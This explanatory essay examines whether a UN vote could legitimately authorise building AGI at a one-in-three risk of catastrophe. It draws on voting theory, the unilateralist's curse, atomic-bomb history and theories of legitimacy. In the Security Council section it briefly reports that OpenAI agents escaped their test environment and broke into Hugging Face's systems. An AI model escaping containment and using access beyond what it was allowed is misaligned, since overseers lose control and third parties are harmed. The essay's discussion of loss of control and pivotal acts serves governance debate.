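# Can a collective decision such as a UN vote authorise building AGI at a one-in-three risk of catastrophe?

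## The question, and who decides today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Many of the people working on it, including the heads of some of those companies, think it could make the world far richer and healthier, but could also cause human extinction or leave humans permanently without control over their future. Governments, philosophers and economists disagree about who may take that risk on everyone's behalf. One natural suggestion is that humanity as a whole should decide, and the United Nations is the closest thing it has to a common decision-making body.

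Suppose a UN body takes up the decision. Its advisers report that building AGI carries a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, and that if things go well the world economy will grow many times faster than it does now. The delegates debate the report, and a large majority votes to build. Does the vote make it right to go ahead?

People who disagree about a case like this are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether building AGI is wise, meaning whether the possible gains are worth the possible losses. Others are asking whether it wrongs anyone, such as a farmer in Malawi who never agreed to the gamble and might have a complaint against the delegates even if it succeeds. Others doubt that the UN has the right to decide at all. An act can pass one of these tests and fail another. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs the patient even if the treatment is the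 best one. A climber who sets out alone in bad weather may be unwise but wrongs nobody. A town council has no right to impose a traffic plan on the next town, however good the plan is. A UN vote bears most directly on the right to decide. It is much less clear whether a vote could also remove the farmer's complaint, and a majority can vote for something unwise.

### Terms

From here on, catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans, a further step than AGI. American officials now use the word differently, and may mean the AI already on sale. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *White House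 Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

Economists usually judge whether a gamble is wise by its expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If carrying on without AGI has a utility of 100, success with AGI 180, and extinction 0, then building has an expected utility of 2/3 × 180 + 1/3 × 0 = 120. That is more than 100, so on this rule the delegates should build. If success has a utility of only 140, the total falls to about 93 and they should not. At a one-in-three risk, the break-even utility for success is 150. People disagree about what the utilities should be, and about whether to count the people who would never be born.

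A decision authorises an act when it makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong someone. A patient's consent, for example, authorises an operation that would otherwise be an assault. A higher total, such as 120 against 100, does not obviously authorise an act, since the total is the same whether or not anyone has asked the people at risk. A body has legitimacy when its decisions make acts permissible and even those who voted the other way have reason to respect those decisions.

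### How large the risk is

The one-in-three figure comes from a model by the economist Charles Jones. Under one set of assumptions in that model, it is roughly the highest extinction risk worth taking for very fast growth. It is not a forecast of the actual risk, and it would be the same if that risk were one in a thousand or nine in ten.

Forecasts of the danger vary widely. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in work on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The mean is close to one in three only by coincidence. The respondents had already chosen to work on such risks, so their estimates probably lean high.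 The question also covered all causes, not just AI, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and added that such a future need not be bad.

Estimates vary even more across a wider group. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven put it at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

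Company heads have mostly spoken in vaguer terms. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, though that is a looser description than extinction. A year later he told the UN Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes both remarks.

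The example therefore gives its delegates better information than a real UN body would have. Nobody could confidently tell such a body that the risk is one in three. It would have to choose among estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, and whoever chose the estimate would largely decide the vote.

### Who decides in practice

No vote on building AGI takes place today. A handful of companies decide what to train, how fast to go and when to release it, under the governments of the countries where they work, which for the leading developers are the United States and China. China has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, while Trump has argued that the United States needs no new laws specific to AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. American officials do test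 new models with the labs, and say they can use existing law against harmful uses.

The companies say that this arrangement is not good enough. *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development before the Council met. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as it needed to make each release safe, but that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected the idea that the companies are stuck in a race. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him calling the race "the product of choices" that the companies made. He said they had promised to slow down if they could, and "They can." If Bengio is right, the companies are already making the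 decision that the example gives to the UN each time they train a model.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has objected to this all year. In February he said that a handful of countries, or "the whims of a few billionaires", could not settle the future of AI, as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported. He opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, companies, academics and civil society, in Geneva on 6 July. He said there that an experiment on our own societies was under way "without a plan and without consent". He added that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", according to Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026).

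Guterres was talking about AI already in use, including in schools and on battlefields, but his point presumably applies more strongly to a gamble with everyone's life. He made two complaints, and they need different remedies. Giving every country a say would answer the one about countries, but it would not mean that their people had consented, especially those whose governments lost the vote or never asked them.

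### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

On 23 September France, which held the UN Security Council's presidency that month, convened a meeting on AI and international security. The fifteen-member Council, which is responsible for peace and security, had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. But this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The meeting followed a recent series of accidents. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face, in its reconstruction of the incident, counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

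Altman asked mostly for practical measures, including common standards for measuring AI systems' capabilities and dangers, quick and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of his requests. Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate the strongest models and verify that others keep their commitments, and shared standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying states of serious incidents.

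Neither list would put the decision whether to build AGI before the Council. Both men wanted states to set rules for how companies test and report, which would leave the choice to go ahead where it is. Altman went further in principle, saying that the most important decisions could not be made by "labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic processes and accountable governments had to shape them. He also warned that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief to justify almost anything, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

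Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry "must not accept too much technological risk" just because the benefits are great. He did not say how much is too much, but it is hard to see how a system with a one-in-three chance of catastrophe could meet his test for evidence. On his stated view, then, a company should refuse to build it even if the UN approved.

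Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took the companies at their word. He said in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their first duty, protecting people. He asked for rigorous testing of the strongest models, for governments to be able to see what the companies are doing, and for better defences against the incidents that testing misses. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to work towards a single set of global principles and standards.

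Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, wanted states to write the rules for AI together within the UN. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said AI must not develop faster than the human ability to understand, assess and control its risks. Russia took nearly the opposite position, that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control and that international talks should proceed by consensus among governments. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes both positions.

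China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, cross-border cooperation, and equal weight on development and security. His sharpest remarks were about access. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, and said AI is a shared asset for all humanity that should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He urged states to promote open-source AI and to let every country choose its own technology. These are demands for a share in what the leading countries build, which a country could get without having any say in whether the most dangerous systems exist.

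The United States refused any new global structure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, so bodies like the Council should help states share good practice and build expertise at home. He also said that fast progress was no reason to pause, and that American representatives would make law for Americans, as other countries' representatives should for their own people. Trump had given a blunter reason the day before, saying that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he was not going to "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reported.

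The argument from ignorance is the weaker one, because a national regulator faces the same ignorance and a UN body could hire experts too. The argument from representation is stronger, because American voters can remove the people who make American law but not a UN delegate from another country. But people in Malawi cannot vote out an American president either, and a catastrophe that began in a Californian data centre would spread beyond the United States. Kratsios's principle therefore suits risks that stay inside the country that takes them.

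Despite the refusal, Washington has kept talking to allies about some national security threats, and the next day Trump received Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House, with AI on the agenda. Before that visit, the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal between them on such incidents, made outside the UN, among the main developments of those weeks.

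## Acting alone, and what a vote corrects

A deal to report incidents would still leave each developer to decide for itself whether to build. This goes wrong even if every developer sincerely wants what is best for humanity. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, someone takes it too often, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. One of the paper's examples is the rabbit in Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one, no matter how many neighbours would have advised against it. In 1859 a wealthy grazier called Thomas Austin released some, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm, and they went on to ruin huge areas of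 farmland.

In their model, N actors each consider the same project, whose true value is unknown and may be negative. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so no actor leans towards building. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly goes ahead with a bad project, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

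Suppose the true value of building AGI is −1, in units where the standard deviation of actors' errors in estimating it is 1. An actor builds wrongly when its error is larger than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five independent actors, the chance that at least one builds is 58%. With 25, it is 99%. The chance rises even though each actor is equally careful, because one actor's error is enough for AGI to be built.

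These figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Real developers read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so their errors overlap, and the curse is milder for five of them than for five independent judges. But Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everybody acts for the common good, and a company that expects to own the result has an extra reason to reach a positive estimate.

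Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that existing institutions often solve the problem. A chemist who sends a doubtful drug candidate on for testing does little harm, because the drug must still go through years of trials meant to catch side effects. He argued that the curse matters most where society has no such protection: very rare and very large disasters, weakly regulated fields, and new technologies. He placed future AI in all three categories. Governments have passed AI laws since then, but while a drug company must still complete trials before it sells a new drug, an AI company needs no comparable permission to train a more capable system.

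### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues concluded that anyone who could go ahead alone should become less willing to do so, just enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. They called this the principle of conformity and described several ways to follow it.

Actors can pool their evidence and argue until they agree. This doesn't work if they cannot identify each other or if the information is dangerous to share, and people often still disagree even when they have all the facts.

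Developers can also correct their own estimates in private. The winner of an auction is usually the person who most overestimated the prize, so a careful bidder offers less than the prize seems to be worth. A careful developer would likewise ask what building is worth given that every other developer has considered it and declined. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, two actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate of the project's value is above 0.54, and four actors do best with a threshold of 1. In the example above, a threshold of 1 would cut the chance that one of four actors builds wrongly from 50% to 9%.

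Actors can instead keep their opinions but give up the decision, a policy Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that picks one decider would remove the bias, even a rule that the tallest person decides. They suggest deferring to existing laws and institutions, or holding a majority vote among those able to act. If nobody can organise a vote, each actor can imagine one and act on the result it expects. National law does not help much when the effects cross borders, since the country most in favour of the project will allow it. But people can create a procedure where none exists. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped their own research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

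The paper leaves open who should vote, which matters a great deal for AGI. A vote among those able to build it would include only people who have already decided that building is a good idea, because others who could have developed the ability thought the project unwise and didn't. Bostrom and colleagues mention giving a vote to everyone affected instead. They also consider excluding any actor that plans to go ahead whatever the result, since it would influence others' choices without accepting any limit on its own.

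*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a general rule of conformity would mostly slow progress. It lists people who did great good against the opinion of their time, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record is unclear, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The record is a weak guide to AGI in any case, because if Semmelweis had been wrong, some doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily, whereas a mistake with AGI could be catastrophic.

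The case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is harder. Most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. One reply in the paper is to extend the imaginary vote to outsiders, many of whom would have supported the leak. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that the colleagues were not neutral, because they had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers exposed. Both replies would also defend an employee who leaks evidence of danger at an AI company, but not the company's own decision to act alone, since the outsiders are the people it puts at risk.

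### Why a majority does better

If the five actors in the example vote, and build only if at least three are in favour, they build wrongly about 3% of the time. With 25 voters, the figure falls to about three in 100,000. The same 25 people, with the same estimates, had a 99% chance of error when any one of them could act alone. Voting reduces the error because the middle estimate decides instead of the highest.

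The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. It applies when a question has a right answer, voters judge it independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being wrong then shrinks towards zero. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted towards the right answer, and with enough tosses the weighted side almost always comes up more often.

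The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s "Jury Theorems" (2021) warns that a secret ballot is not enough to make votes independent. Voters who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading report, and they will then tend to be wrong together. Delegates from 193 countries voting on AGI would mostly read the same scientific panel's report, based largely on test results from a few companies.

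In the example, if half of the variance in each voter's error comes from a source they all share, the majority of five builds wrongly about 11% of the time instead of 3%, and adding voters cannot bring the figure below 8%. If the whole error is shared, the vote is wrong 16% of the time, exactly as often as one person. Shared errors also weaken the curse, since in that last case it makes no difference whether anyone may act alone. So a vote is most useful among people who have reached their views in different ways.

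More realistic versions of Condorcet's theorem therefore no longer imply that a large electorate is almost certain to be right. In these versions, voters are right more often than not across questions in general, but on some questions the evidence points the wrong way, and adding voters does not help. Even a very large electorate can be right only about as often as the available evidence points towards the truth. No society has built AGI before, and the evidence about it may well be misleading.

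Shared incentives distort a vote more than shared evidence does. Suppose each voter hopes for a share of the profits and so overrates building by 1.5. Each one now favours the bad project 69% of the time, and a majority of five approves it 83% of the time. Once voters are more often wrong than right, adding more voters makes the result worse. A vote held only among countries with leading AI companies would run this risk, as would a vote among countries that those companies had promised cheap access.

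Discussion before the vote makes voters more alike and so somewhat less independent, but it also gives each of them more evidence and more arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, discussion usually improves judgement, though groups sometimes follow a bad leader or copy each other's mistakes.

Jury theorems also apply only to questions that have a correct answer. The question of how likely a given system is to escape control has one, even if nobody knows it. Whether a one-in-three risk is worth taking depends partly on what people value, and a philosopher who denies that values can be correct will not accept a large majority as evidence that the majority is right. The theorems also don't address whether the losing side must accept the result, which is a question of legitimacy.

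### How many votes should it take?

Requiring more approvals makes both good and bad projects less likely to pass. The table below shows the effect for the same five voters. The middle column gives the chance that they build when the true value is −1, and the last column gives the chance that they refuse when it is +1.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Builds a bad project | Blocks a good project |
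|---|---|---|
| Any one | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| Four (supermajority) | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring unanimity reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one pessimist can block what everyone else supports. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse story in which the god Baldr must stay among the dead because a single giantess will not weep for him. They also cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

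The right threshold depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compared such rules for organisations choosing between good and bad projects. A majority is best when the voters are equally prone to both errors and a random project is worth nothing on average. If bad projects lose more than good ones gain, the threshold should go up. With the voters in the table, and good and bad projects equally common, a simple majority is best by their formula until a bad project loses about five times what a good one gains. From there to about 150 times, four of the five votes are best. Above that, all five are needed, and beyond about 4,200 times the committee should refuse even if everyone is in favour.

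For AGI, one of the two mistakes is far worse than the other. Delegates who wrongly refuse lose a year's benefits and can vote again next year, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a good reason to require more than a simple majority. How much more depends on how the voters value the loss, and someone who counts all the generations that would never be born could easily put it in the last band.

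The table assumes that everyone votes honestly, but a unanimity rule can also lead people to vote against their own judgement. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied jurors who think about when their own vote matters. Under a unanimity rule, it matters only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that the other eleven must have had evidence of guilt, and vote guilty too. If enough jurors think like this, the rule can produce more wrongful convictions as well as more wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury can make things worse. A delegate with private worries about AGI could vote yes for the same reason.

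Unanimity can also be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses the rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. If an outside influence had captured the judges, we would expect them all to agree whether or not the accused was guilty, so a few dissenters are a sign that the judges were thinking for themselves. Likewise, 193 votes in favour of building AGI would be less reassuring than 150 if every government had relied on the same company's assurances. A sensible rule might therefore require a large supermajority and separate sources of advice, without giving every voter a veto.

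### The bomb and the atmosphere

Scientists had to judge a possible risk to all life when they were developing the atomic bomb. The fear was that the heat of the explosion would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to fuse their neighbours, and so on through the whole atmosphere. Edward Teller raised this possibility in the summer of 1942 with a small group of theorists whom Robert Oppenheimer had gathered at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight people at the July meeting, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski.

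A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it heats the air faster than hot electrons radiate the energy away. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin made pessimistic assumptions, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide, and still found that the losses exceed the gains at every temperature (their summary is quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The physicist Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they also left a small possibility that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way than they had modelled, and thought further work highly desirable. By the time of the report, the United States had already set off five atomic bombs, two of them over cities, relying on earlier versions of the argument.

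Nobody voted on how much risk was acceptable. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure came out slightly lower. He also said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Kent could find no calculation that might have produced such a figure. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

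Taken at face value, Compton's limit was still high. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so a three-in-a-million risk meant some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. A one-in-three risk is about 110,000 times higher than the limit Compton set during a world war against an enemy he thought might get the bomb first.

The project was secret, so the people of New Mexico, where the first test took place, had no say, and neither did any neutral country. A vote could have let the public judge how small the risk had to be, and whether the bomb was worth any risk at all. It would not have improved the physics, which was right and which few voters could have checked. Kent objects that scientists keep making judgements about acceptable risk themselves, case by case, though their expertise is in something else. He wants societies to agree on limits before anyone proposes a risky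 experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it.

The same community was not always right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would not react. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares the two calculations and is glad that the lithium calculation was the one they got wrong. A vote among the designers would not have caught the mistake, since they all shared it.

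The nitrogen calculation in the 1946 report compares two measurable rates and finds a wide safety margin at the temperatures a bomb of the time could reach. Nobody can yet do anything similar for AGI, a system more capable than its makers. If a company did produce such an argument, there would be much less left to vote on.

### "Someone has to act"

Some AI safety researchers accept that a competent worldwide collaboration ought to manage the arrival of AGI. But they say that none exists and that committees tend to work badly, so preventing a catastrophe is the responsibility of whoever can do it. They have in mind a "pivotal act", in which a small group with a powerful AI that it can control takes a drastic step to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. They think the group should then hand the larger questions about the future back to everyone, and let its own opinions shape the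 answers as little as possible.

They are surely right that if a catastrophe is coming and only one group can stop it, that group should not wait for a vote, just as a passer-by who sees a child in a burning house should not wait for the owner's permission to go in. This justifies stopping a dangerous project, but it justifies building AGI only if the builders can control what they build. People who make this argument often think that the builders probably couldn't, and that trying would most likely kill everyone.

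The judgement that no competent collective exists is also an estimate, subject to the same curse. If several groups could act, the first to do so will tend to be the one that trusts everyone else's institutions least and itself most. Sam Altman warned the Security Council about people who see themselves as AI's only trustworthy steward, and that warning applies here, including to his own company. The promise to hand power back afterwards has the same weakness, because keeping that promise is up to the group that holds the power.

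Committees may be bad at running a research project, but deciding to wait takes much less skill. The Asilomar scientists did it without any existing institution, for a technology they all wanted to use. The lack of a competent collective is therefore a good reason not to let a committee design AGI, but a much weaker reason to ignore a committee that asks for a delay.

### "Others will build it anyway"

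This defence is older than AI. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out he thought that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Nielsen writes that he was the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project once it was clear that the Nazis had given up on the bomb, even though the others had lost their original reason for building one. Nielsen admires Rotblat, but also notes that John Wheeler, whose brother died in Italy in 1944, regretted only that they had not built the bomb sooner.

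Whether the defence works for AGI depends on how a second builder changes the total risk. Suppose a rival is certain to build unless stopped, with a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. If a more careful developer can build first at a one-in-four risk and then prevent the rival from building, it cuts the total risk from 33% to 25%, and the defence succeeds. If it cannot stop the rival, and each project has an independent one-in-three chance of catastrophe, the total rises to 56%. The defence therefore requires the developer to be more careful than the rival, to build first, and to end the race by doing so.

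Other researchers doubt that it would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could cause a catastrophe in several separate ways, including misuse and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines, and that some of these could happen long after the first AGI. A winner that had solved alignment would have removed only one of them. But a solution to alignment could spread beyond the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a "flipside" of the curse, in which a single state finds ways to handle the problem and shares them, and others probably adopt them. Acting alone in this way makes everyone safer, and it does not require anyone to build the dangerous system first.

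The claim that a rival is certain to build AGI needs checking too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, notes that only well-resourced states that control AI companies, data centres and chip factories could take part, so there are few possible rivals. Critics of a moratorium reply that each of these states would still gain by breaking it, even if they all preferred that it hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to test that reply, and finds conditions under which a moratorium is in a state's own interest. The example above suggests why. If joining the race raises a state's own risk of destruction from 33% to 56%, it should join only if it thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad for it as extinction. Some governments may hold that view, but they should have to state it openly.

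The people who argue that others will build AGI anyway also create much of that certainty. If five companies each build only because the other four will, all five build, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would have achieved little. Yoshua Bengio's answer, that the race is a product of their own choices, is fair to the five together but harsher on any one of them. A binding decision covering all five would remove the excuse that stopping alone achieves little. A company that sincerely relies on that excuse should therefore want such a decision and be willing to accept it even if the answer is no.

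## What makes a collective decision legitimate

A company that would stop if its rivals stopped has its own reason to welcome a binding decision, but the farmer in Malawi does not. If the delegates vote to build, the farmer faces a one-in-three chance of catastrophe and may ask why a vote in New York should change anything. If the UN has legitimacy, the farmer has a reason to respect the result. Philosophers disagree about where that reason could come from, and the UN vote satisfies some of their accounts better than others.

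### Accepted, wise, just and legitimate

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. A poll can establish legitimacy only in the sociological sense.

Many social scientists, following Max Weber, treat legitimacy as nothing more than people's belief that an institution has the right to rule. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, objects that a government could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. People have often felt bound to obey rulers who had power over them but no right to rule. If AI companies persuaded the public that the UN has the right to decide about AGI, more people would go along with the vote, but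 the UN would have no more right to hold it. A state can also have the right to rule and still lose support because its people are misinformed or overwhelmed by a war.

A legitimate body can also decide badly. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that if a jury convicts an innocent person after a proper trial, the jailer still has a duty not to open the cell, and if it acquits a guilty one, nobody may punish that person privately. Being right does not give anyone the right to decide. Estlund calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If a laboratory had worked out how to control AGI, UN delegates would have an excellent reason to listen to it but no reason to let it decide for everyone.

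In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that much writing about AI governance concentrates on whether the rules produce good outcomes and neglects how people arrive at them. They think legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy, and that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks features needed for legitimacy.

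Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can have the right to rule without being just, because people disagree too much about justice to use it as a common test and because the world needs working institutions to become more just. A UN body could therefore be legitimate even if it shared out the profits from AGI unfairly. But they also hold that extreme injustice, such as persistent violation of basic human rights, destroys legitimacy.

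A legitimate institution gives people what philosophers call content-independent reasons, meaning reasons to follow a rule whatever they think of the rule itself. A club member who has agreed to follow the rules, for example, has a reason to follow even the silly ones. This idea fits a vote against building AGI better than a vote in favour. A vote against would require developers to stop, which is a rule they can follow or break. A vote in favour would expose a farmer to danger without requiring the farmer to do anything, and a reason to follow rules is not obviously a reason to accept that danger.

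### Consent

Simmons starts from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that nobody can come under political power without their own consent. On this view, a state can be good for nearly everyone and still have no authority over someone who never agreed to it, just as a business can be efficient, honest and useful to its customers without gaining the right to make you a customer. Simmons therefore judges legitimacy separately for each person, so the same state can have full authority over one resident and none over their neighbour.

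Consent counts only if it is free and informed, and it cannot bind anyone to an immoral arrangement. A Malawian farmer's consent would also have to reach the UN through the state, its government and its delegate. Simmons writes in *Legitimacy and Authority* that governments get whatever authority they have from their states. If the Malawian state has no authority over the farmer, its delegate has none to pass on to the UN.

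To pass this test, the vote would need free and informed consent from every person, which no UN vote could deliver. Consent from some people would authorise exposing only those people to the risk, and the builders have no way to confine a catastrophe to them. Simmons concludes that even an institution that could not survive if unwilling people stayed out has no right to force them in, however useful it might be.

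If everyone agreed, their consent would authorise even this decision. People accept risks to their own lives when they have surgery, and adults who knew the odds and said yes would have little to complain about. But they would have to agree to this particular risk. Locke says that no rational creature can be supposed to change its condition with the intention of being worse off, so living in a UN member state cannot be taken as agreement to a one-in-three risk of extinction.

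Estlund objects that hardly anyone has consented to their government, so consent theory leads to philosophical anarchism, the view that no state's decisions have a claim to our obedience. Simmons accepts much of that conclusion, though he allows that people who benefit from a just state may owe it something in return. Many readers will reject the conclusion for taxes and traffic laws, but they could still think that a decision that might kill everyone needs more agreement than a speed limit does.

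Immanuel Kant gave an older argument that authority can be legitimate without consent. He thought that people who live side by side without common laws injure one another just by leaving everyone's rights insecure, so each has a duty to enter a civil society. AI companies racing with no common authority over them look rather like Kant's lawless neighbours, so his argument is a reason to bring them under one. Simmons replies that a duty to join some civil society does not show that anyone must obey the particular one that claims authority over them. Kant's argument is also hard to use in favour of building AGI, because he justifies authority by its making everyone's rights secure, and an authority that approved building at this risk would endanger all of those rights at once.

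### An equal say

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, grounds authority in equality instead. Members of a society persistently disagree about justice, so no law can seem fair to all of them. But they can settle their disagreements in a way that visibly treats everyone as an equal, by giving each person an equal say, which Christiano calls public equality. Someone who ignores the result because they are sure they know better puts their own judgement above everyone else's.

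He thinks the argument works best where people have roughly equal stakes in the outcome. His clearest case is a "common world", a group in which nearly all of each person's basic interests are tied up with everyone else's. Modern countries often come close to this because their people share laws, schools and courts, but the world as a whole does not. When the risk is extinction, though, everyone's interests are tied together, so the case for asking everyone is unusually good. *The Right to AI* (2025) already makes a similar case for AI that affects loans and university admissions, based on the democratic principle that the people a decision affects should have some input into it.

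The gains from AGI are less evenly spread than the danger. A shareholder in an AI company, a healthy twenty-year-old and a cancer patient with a year to live have very different reasons for wanting it soon. Equal votes make sense when everyone faces the same risk, but it is less clear that they are fair when some voters expect to gain much more than others.

Christiano believes the long-term goal should be a global political community. Until one exists, he thinks people can have a kind of say in other countries' affairs through their governments' negotiations, provided the governments really represent them and nobody takes unfair advantage. By that standard, the UN vote would need delegates who answer to their own people, and rich countries could not use aid, debt or access to AI to buy the votes of poor ones. The vote would also have to be one in which no group always loses, because Christiano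 holds that a group that never or almost never gets its way has lost its equal say in practice, even if its votes are counted correctly.

Christiano also argues that a democratic assembly, even one that votes fairly, loses its authority when it knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights, because those rights rest on the same equality that gave it authority. His critic Corey Brettschneider would say that the vote still carries some weight but that the violated rights outweigh it. Christiano disagrees, arguing that if a legislature barred one blameless citizen from an election or two, it would be strange to think that the majority's wishes had any force against that citizen's complaint.

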